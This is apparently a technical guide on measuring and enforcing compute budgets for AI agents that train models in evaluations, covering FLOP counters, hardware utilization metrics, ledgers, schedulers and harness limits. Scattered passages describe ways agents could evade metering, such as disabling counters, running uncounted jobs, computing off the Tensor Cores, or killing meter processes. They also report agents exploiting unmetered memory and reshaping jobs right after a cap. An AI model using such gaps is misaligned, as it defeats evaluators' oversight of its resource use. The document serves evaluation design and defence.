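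PyTorch advises using its counter for a few representative steps instead of a long training run if overhead or memory use matters. An evaluator would then count the operations in one step and multiply by the number of steps. This works as long as the agent doesn't change the model, batch size or sequence length during the run.

### Work that software counters miss

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Attention-Driven Training-Free Efficiency Enhancement of Diffusion Models*, made an image generator cheaper to run by dropping its less important tokens, and needed to measure how many FLOPs this saved. They used a counting library called THOP. Its count rose in direct proportion to the number of image tokens, which made them suspicious. The cost of self-attention should grow with the square of that number. They investigated and found that THOP basically left self-attention out. They added the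 missing term themselves for each attention block:

$$F = 4 \times B \times N_a \times (HW)^2 \times C$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, $N_a$ the number of attention layers, $HW$ the number of image tokens and $C$ the number of channels, which corresponds to the width of a language model. The factor is 4 because each layer has two matrix products and the model processes two images for each one it generates. The formula therefore counts a multiplication and its addition as one operation. In FLOPs, the factor would be 8.

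The sample output in DeepSpeed's tutorial seems to have the same gap. It profiles BERT-Large, a language model, and lists 10.74 billion MACs for each of the query, key and value projections in a layer, or 32.22 billion in total. The self-attention block that contains them is listed at 32.23 billion. The difference is too small to include comparing the tokens and combining their information, which should take about 2.7 billion MACs. The figures imply sequences of 128 tokens, and at that length the missing operations are only 2% of the layer's work. At 4,096 tokens, they would be two-thirds as large as everything else in the layer.

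The current source code also intercepts general tensor operations, presumably to catch products like these. A later change, DeepSpeed's *Flops profiler support einops.einsum*, added support for another way of writing a matrix product. A quick test for this kind of error is to double the sequence length. If the count exactly doubles, the tool is leaving out attention.

The same listing shows one layer running at 1,310 TFLOP/s on an A100, whose 16-bit peak is 312 TFLOP/s. According to a note in DeepSpeed's output, such rates can occur because the operation count is theoretical. But the count is correct here, since 4.19 million weights times 10,240 tokens gives the 42.95 billion MACs listed, so the measured time must be too short. The profiler probably stopped timing once the work was queued on the GPU, before the GPU had finished it. The current code waits for the GPU to finish before each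 time reading.

Custom kernels are a bigger problem for evaluations. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, and a fused kernel combines several operations to avoid moving data back and forth. FlopCounterMode counts zero FLOPs for an operation that has no formula, unless PyTorch can break it down into operations that have one. The same applies to kernels written in Triton, a popular language for writing custom kernels.

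*Better Models, Faster Training* (Sadashivaiah, Dasoulas et al., 2026) describes a Triton kernel for a variant of attention used in models of gene activity. The kernel reached 515 TFLOP/s on an H100, compared with 361 for FlashAttention-2, a widely used kernel for ordinary attention. The researchers calculated the FLOPs with their own formula. A software counter without that formula would record zero for this part of the model. A simple formula would also be inaccurate, because the kernel skips blocks that contain only padding and recalculates part of the forward pass during the backward pass. If a quarter of each sequence is padding, only 0.75², or 56%, of the token pairs are real, and a formula that ignores this overestimates the FLOPs in the forward pass by almost 80%. PyTorch's built-in attention formulas also overcount, because they include the half of the work that the causal mask makes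 unnecessary.

This undercounting favours the most capable agents. *Singularity-Bench* treats writing fast kernels as part of the task, and an agent that writes its own may do more training than its competitors while its recorded FLOPs go down.

According to the documentation for the development version of PyTorch, *FlopCounterMode* by default adds a Triton kernel's FLOPs without running the kernel, so the memory that should hold the result stays unchanged. An evaluator who switched on the counter during a live training run could ruin the run. The option `skip_unsupported` makes the kernels run, and the counter can list the operations for which it found no formula. This list is worth checking before trusting any total.

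Some tools depend on even less reliable clues. TraceLens, which analyses recordings of GPU runs, works out the FLOPs of certain fused kernels from their names, according to AMD's *Triton kernel performance model in TraceLens*. PyTorch 2.4 and 2.5 give these kernels generic names by default, so TraceLens reports zero FLOPs for them.

Finally, a software counter covers only the process it runs in. In reinforcement learning, a separate program often generates the answers, so a counter in the training process misses that computation, which makes up a quarter of the FLOPs even in the simplest form of GRPO. An agent could also start a second training run without the counter, deliberately or not.

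### What ordinary GPU utilization measures

A hardware counter doesn't depend on how the training program is written, and on ordinary processors it can come close to a true count of operations. In *Applying the Roofline Model for Deep Learning performance optimizations*, Czaja, Grygielski and colleagues (2020) read counters on an Intel processor that record each floating-point instruction, then multiplied the counts by how many numbers each instruction handles. They checked the result against programs whose operations they could count by hand. To exclude the overhead of loading data, they ran each test again without the calculation and subtracted that count. The method could not measure max pooling, which picks the largest of several values, because the counters don't count comparisons as floating-point operations.

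NVIDIA's detailed profilers can also count operations on a GPU, but they slow the program down, so they suit short tests better than ten-hour sessions. Continuous monitoring can use activity counters instead. The most familiar is the "GPU utilization" that NVIDIA's `nvidia-smi` command displays, which is the percentage of recent time during which at least one kernel was running.

Utilization therefore can't be used to count FLOPs. An H100 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, which work in parallel, and utilization is 100% whether a kernel occupies one of them or all of them. Kernels that only copy data or wait for another GPU also count. Ten hours at 100% utilization could mean almost no FLOPs or close to the maximum of 3.6 × 10¹⁹. In the pre-training task described earlier, the fastest agent's program ran at three times the rate of the slowest, but both would probably have shown nearly full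 utilization. Utilization does show whether a GPU is idle, and *TasteVal* uses it only for that.

### Deriving overall FLOP utilization

Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA propose a better measure in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is a program's model FLOPs per second divided by the chip's peak rate. An NVIDIA review of several large clusters had found an average MFU of about 20%, below the 35% to 50% that the reviewers considered healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported MFU, because each training program has to calculate it. Pedersen and colleagues wanted a figure for the rest that required no code changes.

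Overall FLOP utilization (OFU) tracks activity in the Tensor Cores, the parts of the GPU built for multiplying matrices. On an H100, the Tensor Cores in each multiprocessor perform 4,096 16-bit FLOPs per clock cycle, while the ordinary units perform 256 32-bit FLOPs. Matrix products make up about 99.8% of the FLOPs in a transformer layer, so monitoring the Tensor Cores is enough for normal training.

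One counter gives the tensor-pipe activity (TPA), the fraction of cycles in which the Tensor Cores are executing instructions. Another gives the current clock frequency $f$. If the chip has $S$ multiprocessors that each perform $k$ FLOPs in an active cycle, then

$$\text{actual FLOP/s} \approx \text{TPA} \times S \times k \times f, \qquad \text{peak FLOP/s} = S \times k \times f_{\max}.$$

Dividing one by the other cancels $S$ and $k$ and leaves

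$$\text{OFU} = \text{TPA} \times \frac{f}{f_{\max}}.$$

Calculating OFU requires the correct maximum frequency, but no information about the model or the number format. The H100's Tensor Cores run at up to 1,830 MHz in the formats common in training, and 132 × 4,096 × 1,830 million gives the official peak of 989 TFLOP/s. Other parts of the chip reach 1,980 MHz, and dividing by that figure would make OFU about 8% too low.

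The chip rarely runs at its maximum clock speed because it slows down to limit power and heat. While an H100 continuously multiplied large 16-bit matrices, Pedersen and colleagues measured clock speeds from about 1,201 to 1,558 MHz, with an average of 1,352 MHz. At that average, OFU would be only 74% even if the Tensor Cores were active in every cycle. The ten-hour run therefore could not come close to its theoretical maximum on this kind of work.

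The clock reading is a snapshot, whereas the activity counter reports an average, so infrequent readings add some noise. The noise was small in a 50-minute test on a GB200, where readings every 30 seconds kept the error within 0.22 percentage points for an OFU of around 55%. Longer intervals are inadvisable because the activity counter averages over at most 30 seconds.

### Tile padding

Even a perfect hardware reading would exceed the model FLOPs, since the chip does more arithmetic than the mathematics requires. One reason is that kernels divide a matrix product into fixed-size tiles. If the matrix doesn't fit a whole number of tiles, the kernel fills the last ones with zeros and multiplies the zeros too. For matrix dimensions $M$, $N$ and $K$ and tile dimensions $T_M$, $T_N$ and $T_K$, the chip executes

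$$2 \left\lceil \frac{M}{T_M} \right\rceil T_M \times \left\lceil \frac{N}{T_N} \right\rceil T_N \times \left\lceil \frac{K}{T_K} \right\rceil T_K$$

FLOPs instead of $2MNK$. The brackets mean rounding up.

Padding adds proportionally more work for small matrices, because it is always less than one tile in each direction, however large the matrix is. If tiles are 128 by 128 and we ignore padding in the third dimension, a square result with 4,200 rows and columns grows to 4,224 each way, which adds about 1% to the work. A result with 1,100 grows to 1,152, which adds 10%, and one with 140 grows to 256, which more than triples the work. Many recent kernels also group tiles into clusters and round up to a whole cluster. A dimension of 384 is three tiles of 128, but with clusters of two the kernel computes four, a third more than necessary.

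Pedersen and colleagues measured the overhead on H100 and GB200 chips. For square matrices of at least 4,096 rows, it averaged 2% to 3% (at most about 9%) when the size was a multiple of 128, and around 5% (at most about 12%) when it wasn't. Below 512 rows it could exceed 50%. They point out that such small sizes are rare in training large models. Agents in evaluations will use them more often. For example, LoRA's added matrices may be only 16 numbers wide, although they account for little of the total work. When a model writes eight answers at once, its matrix products have eight rows, so with 64-row tiles seven-eighths of the arithmetic would be padding.

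### Tests on single matrix products

Pedersen and colleagues tested how well OFU predicts MFU by running 500 matrix products of random shapes for each of seven combinations of chip and number format. Each product ran for five minutes. They could calculate the true MFU because a single product takes exactly $2MNK$ FLOPs. They then corrected OFU for padding, using a profiler's count of the FLOPs the chip executed. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points.

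| Chip and format | Error of OFU | Error after correction | Within 2 points after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit (FP16) | 1.90 | 0.06 | 100% |
| H100, TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 | 99% |
| H100, 8-bit (FP8) | 1.58 | 0.07 | 100% |
| GB200, 16-bit (FP16) | 1.08 | 1.04 | 100% |
| GB200, TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 | 100% |
| GB200, 8-bit (FP8) | 0.64 | 0.70 | 100% |
| GB200, 4-bit (NVFP4) | 1.21 | 1.15 | 95% |

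(TF32 is a reduced-precision format for speeding up 32-bit calculations.)

Padding explains nearly all of the error on the H100. Correcting for it helps much less on the GB200 and leaves OFU about one percentage point too low. Pedersen and colleagues suspect that this remaining error comes from the overhead of sampling the counters so often. The uncorrected column is the relevant one for evaluations, because the correction needs a separate profiler run for every matrix product. At an OFU of 35%, an error of two percentage points is about 6% of the FLOPs.

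### Activation recomputation

Recomputing activations usually adds more to the hardware count than padding does. If a program recomputes all activations, each token takes about $8N$ hardware FLOPs, while the model FLOPs stay at $6N$. The extra third saves memory but adds no training, so it shouldn't count as delivered compute.

Pedersen and colleagues found this in an eight-billion-parameter model that generates images and videos, trained on 256 GB200s. The training program reported an MFU of 26%, but OFU was 34%. The program's formula left out the recomputed forward pass, and including it raised the figure to 33%. Strictly, 26% was the correct MFU because MFU excludes repeated work, while 33% is a hardware utilization. An evaluator who wants to measure delivered compute would use the 26% figure.

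A hardware count can also be lower than a formula suggests if the program uses a method that needs less arithmetic. Czaja and colleagues compared three implementations of convolution, an operation common in image models. The fastest used only about 31% of the processor's peak rate on a single thread, because its method needs fewer operations. A slower one reached 86%, so high utilization does not prove that a program is efficient.

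### The 608 production jobs

Pedersen and colleagues also compared OFU with the MFU that Megatron-LM reported for training jobs, which are more complex than single matrix products. An internal research group at NVIDIA had run the 608 jobs over two weeks in 2025, using between 8 and 5,888 H100s per job. The two measures averaged 25.0% and 25.1%, but only because errors in both directions cancelled out. For individual jobs, the mean difference was 6.2 percentage points and the correlation was $r = 0.53$, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Pedersen and colleagues looked into the largest differences and found two mistakes in how Megatron-LM counted FLOPs.

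One error in Megatron-LM's FLOPs formula affected a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, trained on 288 GPUs. To reduce computation, the model compressed each token's representation from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts. The formula counted the experts' operations as if they used all 2,048 numbers, which inflated the FLOPs roughly threefold. The job reported an MFU of 54.27% and looked like one of the most efficient in the fleet, while the hardware counters showed 25.58%. Using the correct dimensions and including the FLOPs for compression and expansion gave an MFU of 18.45%.

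The corrected figure, 18.45%, is still seven points below OFU. Full recomputation would raise it to 24.6% and close most of the gap, but Pedersen and colleagues don't report whether the job used it. A harness that enforced a FLOP limit with the faulty formula would have stopped this job after it had used about a third of its allowance.

The other mistake concerned an eight-billion-parameter model that mixed four kinds of layers: attention, Mamba (an alternative to attention that doesn't compare every pair of tokens), ordinary feed-forward and mixture-of-experts. That version of Megatron-LM had no formula for mixed models, so it counted every layer as attention plus ordinary feed-forward. It reported an MFU of 24.51%, while OFU was 15.56%. With a formula for each type of layer, later runs of a similar model reported an MFU of 17.8% to 18.0%, close to their OFU of 18.5% to 18.7%.

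Without the 82 affected jobs, the correlation rises to 0.78. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that large differences consistently came from wrong FLOP formulas, not from OFU. That holds for the cases they investigated, but one in six of the remaining jobs still differed by more than ten points. The 48 jobs with 16 GPUs differed by 12.2 points on average, with little variation between them, which suggests a systematic cause that the paper doesn't identify. Agreement was best for jobs with 768 or more GPUs, where the average difference was always below five points, but evaluations usually involve far smaller runs. The six jobs with eight GPUs differed by 7.5 points on average, about a quarter of their reported MFU, though six jobs are too few to conclude much.

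OFU seems more reliable for noticing problems. A training run for a robotics model on 256 H100s had a suspiciously low OFU because a debugging option made the machines check every exchange of data between GPUs. Switching the option off raised OFU by a factor of 2.5. An agent that makes the same mistake under a GPU-hour limit would lose most of its compute without any error message.

### From OFU to FLOPs

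Multiplying OFU by the peak rate, the running time and the number of GPUs gives an estimate of the hardware FLOPs:

$$C_{\text{hardware}} \approx G \times \text{OFU} \times P \times t$$

Suppose OFU averages 35% over the ten-hour run on one H100. In 16-bit formats, the peak is 989 TFLOP/s, so the chip executed 0.35 × 989 × 10¹² × 36,000, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. In 8-bit formats, the peak is 1,978 TFLOP/s and the total doubles to about 2.5 × 10¹⁹. With TF32, the total would be half the 16-bit figure. OFU is 35% in all three cases because the counter records active cycles, not the number of operations per cycle. The evaluator therefore has to supply the format to calculate the total.

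Many runs mix formats. If $F_i$ is the number of FLOPs in format $i$ and $P_i$ is the peak rate for that format, the right peak to use is

$$P_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sum_i F_i}{\sum_i F_i / P_i}.$$

If half the operations are 8-bit and half are 16-bit, the effective peak is 1,319 TFLOP/s and the ten-hour run comes to about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

Pedersen and colleagues used this formula for a large training run on 6,144 GB200s. Across the run's 174 jobs, each job's average OFU and average MFU had a correlation of 0.977. During debugging, the team sometimes switched from a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit numbers to 16-bit only. The operations per second stayed roughly the same, but OFU went up because the peak is lower for 16-bit numbers, so the same work was a larger share of it. Anyone using OFU as a direct measure of work would have wrongly concluded that the work had increased.

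An agent's code usually shows which number format it requested, but the hardware may use a different one. For example, NVIDIA's matrix library sometimes runs TF32 operations on the chip's 16-bit pipeline. A short run under a profiler that counts operations separately for each format is more reliable than reading the code, provided the agent doesn't change the format afterwards.

OFU also doesn't count operations that run outside the Tensor Cores. These are negligible in normal training, but a program can do its matrix products in 32-bit arithmetic on the chip's ordinary units. At 256 FLOPs per cycle per multiprocessor and 1,980 MHz, those units can deliver up to 67 TFLOP/s across the chip, or 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs in ten hours, while OFU stays at zero. An agent could use this to train without the operations being counted, although it would train at a small fraction of the chip's normal speed.

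The hardware total is still not the delivered compute. Suppose padding adds 5% to the necessary work, the agent recomputes all activations, and the run behind the submitted model accounts for 60% of the FLOPs, with earlier training runs making up the rest. These figures are invented, but they show how much of the total can disappear:

| 16-bit run with an OFU of 35% | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Hardware FLOPs in ten hours | 1.25 × 10¹⁹ |
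| Without tile padding | 1.19 × 10¹⁹ |
| Without recomputation (model FLOPs) | 8.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Final training run only (delivered compute) | 5.3 × 10¹⁸ |

By the $6ND$ rule, the last figure corresponds to about 220 million tokens for a four-billion-parameter model, while the hardware total would suggest 520 million. The counters record activity on the chip but can't attribute it to a particular training run, so the evaluator has to match the readings with a log of when each run started and stopped.

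## Metering use and stopping a run at the limit

To enforce a compute limit, a harness has to keep a running total of use and stop the work when the total reaches the allowance. This is difficult when the agent trains models, because one short command can start a job that runs for a day.

*RSI Arena* is a useful example because ten agents shared one cluster for six days, from 29 September 2026, and ran into most kinds of limit. Each agent had to turn the same base model, with about 30 billion parameters, into an assistant. Huang and colleagues gave every agent the same allowances:

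| Limit per agent | Amount |
|---|---|
| GPU time in total | 1,000 GPU-hours |
| The agent's own model calls | $300 |
| GPUs at one time | 8, plus up to 8 that the scheduler could take back |
| Length of one job | 24 hours |
| Storage | 400 GiB |
| Elapsed time | 144 hours |

An agent that kept 16 GPUs busy would use up its 1,000 GPU-hours in 62.5 hours, so it could not hold them for the whole six days. The number of GPUs each agent could use at once was capped because the ten agents shared 64, and giving each its own 16 would have taken 160. The agents could not all have used their full allowances, which add up to 10,000 GPU-hours, because 64 GPUs can supply only 9,216 in 144 hours. An allowance on a shared cluster does not guarantee that the agent can use it, and one eight-GPU job waited in the queue for 30 hours and 43 minutes.

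The procedure is the same for one GPU as for 64. The evaluator keeps the meter and the access keys away from the agent and records all use in one ledger. The evaluator also checks each job before it starts, meters it while it runs, stops it at the limit, and scores whatever exists at that point.

### Keep the meter and the keys outside the sandbox

In *RSI Arena*, the separate management machine described earlier did this job. Agents had internet access from their own virtual machines but could call models and use the cluster's GPUs only through the organisers' platform, which metered both.

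Keeping the meter outside the sandbox matters because an agent with administrator rights there can stop any process, edit any file and change the clock. It might stop the meter without meaning to cheat, for example by killing a process it doesn't recognise to free up memory. Keeping a model API key inside the sandbox is just as risky, since any program there can use it to make calls that the harness doesn't record. If software in the sandbox has to call a model, the evaluator can give it a temporary key that works only through the harness and only for this run's budget.

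In the ten-hour run, the H100 is inside the sandbox, so the agent uses it directly rather than through a platform. The evaluator can meter the whole machine instead. The host records when it attached the GPU and shuts the virtual machine down ten hours later, regardless of what the agent has done.

This doesn't cover compute that the agent finds elsewhere on the internet. In *Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems*, Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues (2026) switched off the sandbox's network. That is the safest choice when a task needs no downloads, but agents that choose their own training data usually need some network access.

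### Keep one ledger for each run

The ledger is a list of charges and credits, stored on disk outside the sandbox. Each entry records the job or call, the number of GPUs, the start and end times, and why it ended. Everything the agent starts should count against the same ledger, including helper agents, repeated attempts and work after a restart.

Restarts are common in long evaluations. The ten agents in *RSI Arena* went through 57 sessions because a session restarted when a provider failed or the organisers updated the platform. A counter held only in memory resets to zero at each restart, so an agent that had six sessions could in principle use almost 6,000 GPU-hours under a limit of 1,000. The harness should record the GPU time used to disk as it accrues and read the total back before it lets the agent continue.

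Failed and repeated attempts need entries in the ledger too. In *GateTruth*, a benchmark in which language models write and repair chip designs, Bhadra (2026) checked the metered cost of one round of tests against the bills of three providers. The total, $51.08, was higher than the sum of the costs reported for the accepted answers because it included calls that the harness had repeated after network failures. Similarly, Slurm, which schedules GPU jobs on the *RSI Arena* cluster, can put an interrupted job back in the queue under its old number. Its accounting command shows only the latest attempt unless the user asks for all of them, so a ledger built on the default output would omit the hours used by earlier attempts.

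One ledger can hold separate balances for GPU time and model calls, but the evaluator has to decide what happens when one runs out first. Grok 4.7 used up its money for model calls at hour 102, with 698 GPU-hours left. It could no longer issue commands, so the platform ended the session and submitted the model Grok had put forward at hour 95.

### Check each job before it starts

The cheapest moment to enforce a limit is before a job gets its GPUs. The agent states how many GPUs it wants and for how long at most, and the harness works out whether the remaining budget would cover the job if it ran for all of that time. Suppose an agent has $B$ GPU-hours left, its running jobs may still use $R$ of them, and a new job needs $g$ GPUs. The longest time the harness can allow is

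$$t_{\max} = \min\left(\frac{B - R}{g},\ T_{\text{job}},\ T_{\text{end}}\right),$$

where $T_{\text{job}}$ is the limit on a single job and $T_{\text{end}}$ is the time left until the deadline.

With 60 GPU-hours left and nothing else running, an eight-GPU job can run for at most 60 / 8 = 7.5 hours. If another job is running on four GPUs and may continue for five more hours, it could use 20 of those GPU-hours. That leaves 40 for the new job, which can run for at most five hours.

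The claim $R$ is easy to forget, but without it the agent could submit two eight-GPU jobs at once, each for 7.5 hours. Both would pass the check, because each fits within the 60 GPU-hours, and together they would use 120. The harness therefore has to reserve a job's full GPU-hours when it admits the job and return any unused hours when the job ends.

The drawback of reserving time in advance is that agents have to estimate how long their jobs will take. An agent that asks for too little time loses the end of its training run, and one that asks for too much ties up budget it could have used for a parallel experiment. The alternative is to admit any job while the balance is above zero and kill it when the balance runs out. This uses the whole allowance but makes the stopping time harder to predict. For long training jobs, reserving time seems better because the agent knows the latest time its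 job can end.

### What Slurm, containers and GPU partitions can cap

A scheduler such as Slurm decides which jobs get which GPUs and when. It can cap the number of GPUs an account can use at once, the length of each job, and the account's total GPU time. Administrators can enforce the total with either of the two policies above, having Slurm start a job only if the remaining allowance covers its full time limit, or start it regardless and kill it when the allowance runs out.

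A container separates a group of processes from the rest of a machine. The operating system can cap its processor cores, main memory and number of processes, and the evaluator can choose which GPUs it can use and whether it has a network connection. An ordinary container has no limit on elapsed time or GPU time, so the harness has to stop it from outside.

GPU partitioning limits the rate of computation. NVIDIA's version divides an H100 into up to seven parts, each with its own multiprocessors and memory. A whole H100 can execute at most 3.6 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit FLOPs in ten hours, so a seventh of one can execute no more than about 5 × 10¹⁸. Partitioning doesn't limit how long a run lasts, so it caps total compute only when combined with a time limit.

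| Mechanism | What it can cap | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Slurm | GPUs held, length of a job, total GPU-hours, main memory | How much work the GPUs do |
| Container | Processor cores, main memory, processes, visible GPUs, network access | Elapsed time and GPU-hours |
| GPU partition | Share of the chip's multiprocessors and memory | How long the agent uses it |
| Gateway for model calls | Calls, tokens, spending | Everything that runs on the GPUs |

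Agents sometimes find resources that nobody thought to meter. In *RSI Arena*, a job could reserve main memory on its machine without using any of the agent's budget. MiniMax M3.1 Flash ran four single-GPU jobs that each reserved 120 GB. Together they took up so much of one machine's memory that four other GPUs sat idle and another agent's job could not start. Huang and colleagues investigated and found that eight agents had submitted 427 jobs in 24 hours that asked for more than 64 GB per GPU. They then capped requests at that level. One minute later, Grok 4.7 changed its evaluation jobs from one GPU with 80 GB to two GPUs with 120 GB, so its extra memory now used up GPU-hours.

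### Why evaluators usually count FLOPs and don't cap them

None of these mechanisms can stop a job after 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The chip's activity counters don't keep a running total of operations, and a software counter runs inside the agent's own training program, where the agent could switch it off.

An evaluator can guarantee that a run stays within a FLOP limit by converting the limit into time at the chip's peak rate. At its 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s, an H100 needs 2.8 hours to perform 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so a 16-bit run that ends after 2.8 hours cannot have exceeded that limit. However, a typical program reaches perhaps 40% of the peak and would get only 40% of its allowance, which makes this method too restrictive for most purposes.

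The evaluator could instead use a formula to estimate FLOPs during the run and stop the job when the estimate reaches the limit. An error in the formula, like the one in the Megatron-LM formula described earlier, would then make the job stop too early or too late.

A direct cap works when the evaluator controls the training code. A remote training service like the one Meng and colleagues used runs each update itself, so it can calculate the FLOPs of the next update and refuse to run it if it would exceed the remaining compute budget. However, agents can't write their own training loops with such a service.

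### Checks between steps and forced stops

Bhadra describes the enforcement in *GateTruth* as "cooperative rather than preemptive". The loop that drives the agent checks tokens, elapsed time and tool calls before each call to the model and after each tool finishes. It never interrupts a call or a tool in progress, so a long one can overshoot the budget before the next check. The harness then halts the agent and scores the design as it stands. A separate $300 cap on spending across the whole test campaign can also end a run.

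Checking the budget between tool calls is good enough for *GateTruth* because its steps are short. Dividing each model's median working time by its median number of tool calls gives about 2 to 19 seconds per step. This design would work poorly for training, where one tool call may launch a job that runs all night, because the loop would not check the budget again until the job ended.

A harness can stop a run immediately or let the current step finish first. Avanesyan and colleagues used both methods in their benchmark of twelve research problems. After an hour, the harness cancels the agent's loop and grades the submission that exists at that moment. No single command may take more than 40 minutes, which leaves the agent at least 20 minutes for everything else. Once the agent has used a million tokens, the harness lets the current model call finish but blocks the next one. The budget of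 200 tool calls never takes effect, because each call adds messages to the conversation and the run always reaches its limit of 200 messages first.

Cancelling the agent's loop does not necessarily stop its training. The job may be running on another machine or in the background, where it continues after the command that launched it has returned. A forced stop has to reach every process the agent started. Stopping the whole container or virtual machine is more reliable than looking for individual processes, and on a cluster the scheduler can cancel all of the account's jobs.

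Something other than the harness should also be able to end a job. If the harness sets a time limit in the scheduler when it admits the job, the scheduler will stop the job when the limit is reached, even if the harness has crashed.

### How Inspect's limits behave

Many evaluators don't write a harness from scratch. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has limits built in, and Avanesyan and colleagues built their harness on it. The limits apply to a sample, meaning one attempt at one task, or to a chosen block of code. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* explains how each one works:

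| Limit | What it counts | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Clock time | At the first point where the program pauses to wait for something |
| Working time | Clock time minus waiting, for instance for a busy provider | At periodic checks, such as at a model call |
| Tokens | All tokens, output tokens only, or a weighted sum | When the program calls the model |
| Cost | Tokens multiplied by the prices that the evaluator entered | When the program calls the model |
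| Turns | Answers from the model | When Inspect records an answer |
| Messages | Messages in the conversation | At a model call or when the conversation changes |

The time limit comes closest to a forced stop. The program pauses whenever it waits for a model or a tool, so it usually stops soon after reaching the limit.

A run can exceed its token or cost limit by one call. Suppose an agent has used 499,000 of its 500,000 tokens, its conversation is 100,000 tokens long, and the next answer can be up to 16,000 tokens. The call still goes ahead, and the total can reach 615,000, which is 23% over the limit. A separate setting caps the length of a single answer, but most of the excess in this example comes from the input.

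Working time is meant to be fairer than clock time, since it leaves out delays that the agent didn't cause. But it has a serious gap for training, because Inspect doesn't count background processes in the sandbox while the sample is waiting. An agent could start a training run in the background, and its GPU time would go uncounted whenever the agent's model calls had to wait. UK AISI warns that a sample can run much longer than its working limit and recommends always setting a time limit as well.

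When an agent calls a helper agent as a tool, Inspect makes a new copy of the helper's limits for each call. A helper with a limit of 500,000 tokens can therefore use 5 million in ten calls. The sample's token limit still counts tokens from every call, so the evaluator should set both limits. When a helper reaches its limit, the main agent receives a message about it and continues.

A token limit on a block of code counts only the tokens used inside that block. If the program crashes and starts the block again, the count restarts at zero, so the run can exceed the intended total unless the evaluator subtracts the earlier use from the new limit. Inspect records usage in its log, where the evaluator can find the earlier figure.

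The built-in limits don't include one for GPU-hours, but evaluators can add it by having the program raise the same error the built-in limits use. A short function could read the GPU balance from the ledger before each model call and end the sample when nothing is left. Because this check would run only between steps, the training jobs also need their own time limits in the scheduler.

By design, Inspect's cost limit excludes calls to models that monitor the agent or approve its actions, so a sample's reported cost can exceed the limit. This exclusion is sensible because the evaluator chose to run those models, but a reader could mistake the difference for a breach.

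### How far a run can overshoot

If a harness checks use at regular intervals, the worst case is a run that reaches its limit just after a check. With $g$ GPUs, an interval of $\Delta t$ between checks and a delay of $d$ between the check and the actual stop,

$$\text{overshoot} \le g \times (\Delta t + d).$$

For 16 GPUs and a check every five minutes, that is 16 × 5/60, or about 1.3 GPU-hours, plus the stopping delay. The table applies the formula to the limits of *RSI Arena*, using example intervals.

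| GPUs | Longest time until the stop | Overshoot (GPU-hours) | Share of 1,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 minute | 0.3 | 0.03% |
| 16 | 5 minutes | 1.3 | 0.13% |
| 16 | 5 minutes, plus 10 to save the model | 4 | 0.4% |
| 8 | 24 hours | 192 | 19% |
| 16 | 24 hours | 384 | 38% |

The last two rows show what happens if the harness checks the balance only when a job starts. An agent with one GPU-hour left could launch a 24-hour job on 16 GPUs and use 384 GPU-hours. Only the limit on job length would then stop the job.

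Checking every minute instead of every five saves about one GPU-hour here, which hardly matters for a budget of 1,000. It matters more for small budgets, such as the ten-hour run, where five minutes is 0.8% of the allowance. The evaluator can avoid most of the overshoot by reserving time in advance, because the scheduler can then stop the run at an exact time rather than at the next check.

### Leave time to save the model

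A job that ends without warning loses all progress since its last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model in training). If it stops while writing a checkpoint, that file may be unusable. The evaluator can prevent these losses by warning the job before the forced stop. In the example with 60 GPU-hours left, the eight-GPU job could receive a warning after 7 hours and 15 minutes and stop at 7 hours and 30 minutes. The 15 minutes for saving use 2 of the 60 GPU-hours.

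This reserve should be part of the limit. If compute used during the grace period didn't count, an agent could ignore the warning and train for another 15 minutes.

The time a job needs to save a checkpoint depends on the checkpoint's size. In a 16-bit format, the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model take up about 60 GB. To resume training later, an agent must also save the optimizer state. AdamW keeps two running averages for every parameter, which add 240 GB in 32-bit format. At an assumed write speed of 1 GB per second, saving takes one minute for the weights alone and five minutes with the optimizer state. A LoRA adapter is far smaller and takes seconds to save.

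Storage can be the tighter limit. In *RSI Arena*, each agent had 400 GiB, which would hold one full checkpoint of 300 GB but not two. Four agents filled their quotas at least once, and jobs failed as a result. An agent that writes the new checkpoint before deleting the old one needs room for both, so the evaluator should account for this when setting the quota.

Agents can also limit the work lost to a sudden stop by saving checkpoints regularly. A run on eight GPUs that saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes loses at most 4 GPU-hours of work.

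### Score what exists

The harness needs a model to score when the run reaches its limit. In *RSI Arena*, agents could nominate a checkpoint at any time and replace it as often as they liked. The platform checked the files and copied them to a separate registry, where the agent could not change them. The latest accepted nomination became the final model. Several agents used this to secure a backup. Kimi K3 nominated an early checkpoint at hour 23, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash nominated a model it called "the known-broken model."

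Avanesyan and colleagues instruct their agents to produce a valid submission early and keep it valid. An agent that runs out of time then loses only the improvements it had yet to make. This instruction seems worth giving to every agent, unless the evaluation is meant to test whether agents plan for the deadline unprompted.

*RSI Arena* let agents nominate only checkpoints from completed jobs. GLM-5.3 could not submit its best model on that day because the job that produced it had reached the 24-hour limit. Step 5 Preview could not submit its best checkpoint because it had cancelled the job that produced it. The rule ties each model to a job in the records, which helps with later checks, but "completed" turned out to be weak evidence of proper training. Two of Step 5 Preview's models were unchanged copies because training had crashed, yet the scheduler recorded the jobs as completed. It would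 be better to accept any intact checkpoint saved before the job's limit and link it to the job's number, whatever the job's final status.

Scoring must still work when the agent has no GPU time left. In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours of GPU time to train a model that turns questions into database queries. In one run, the program managing the GPU also applied this limit to the final tests. The agent had saved its model but skipped one of the two accuracy benchmarks.

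### Preempted jobs and crashes

About 12% of the 5,391 GPU jobs in *RSI Arena* ended in preemption, meaning the scheduler took their GPUs back. Agents knew this could happen to half of the GPUs they were allowed to hold, so saving often or running short jobs on those GPUs was part of the task.

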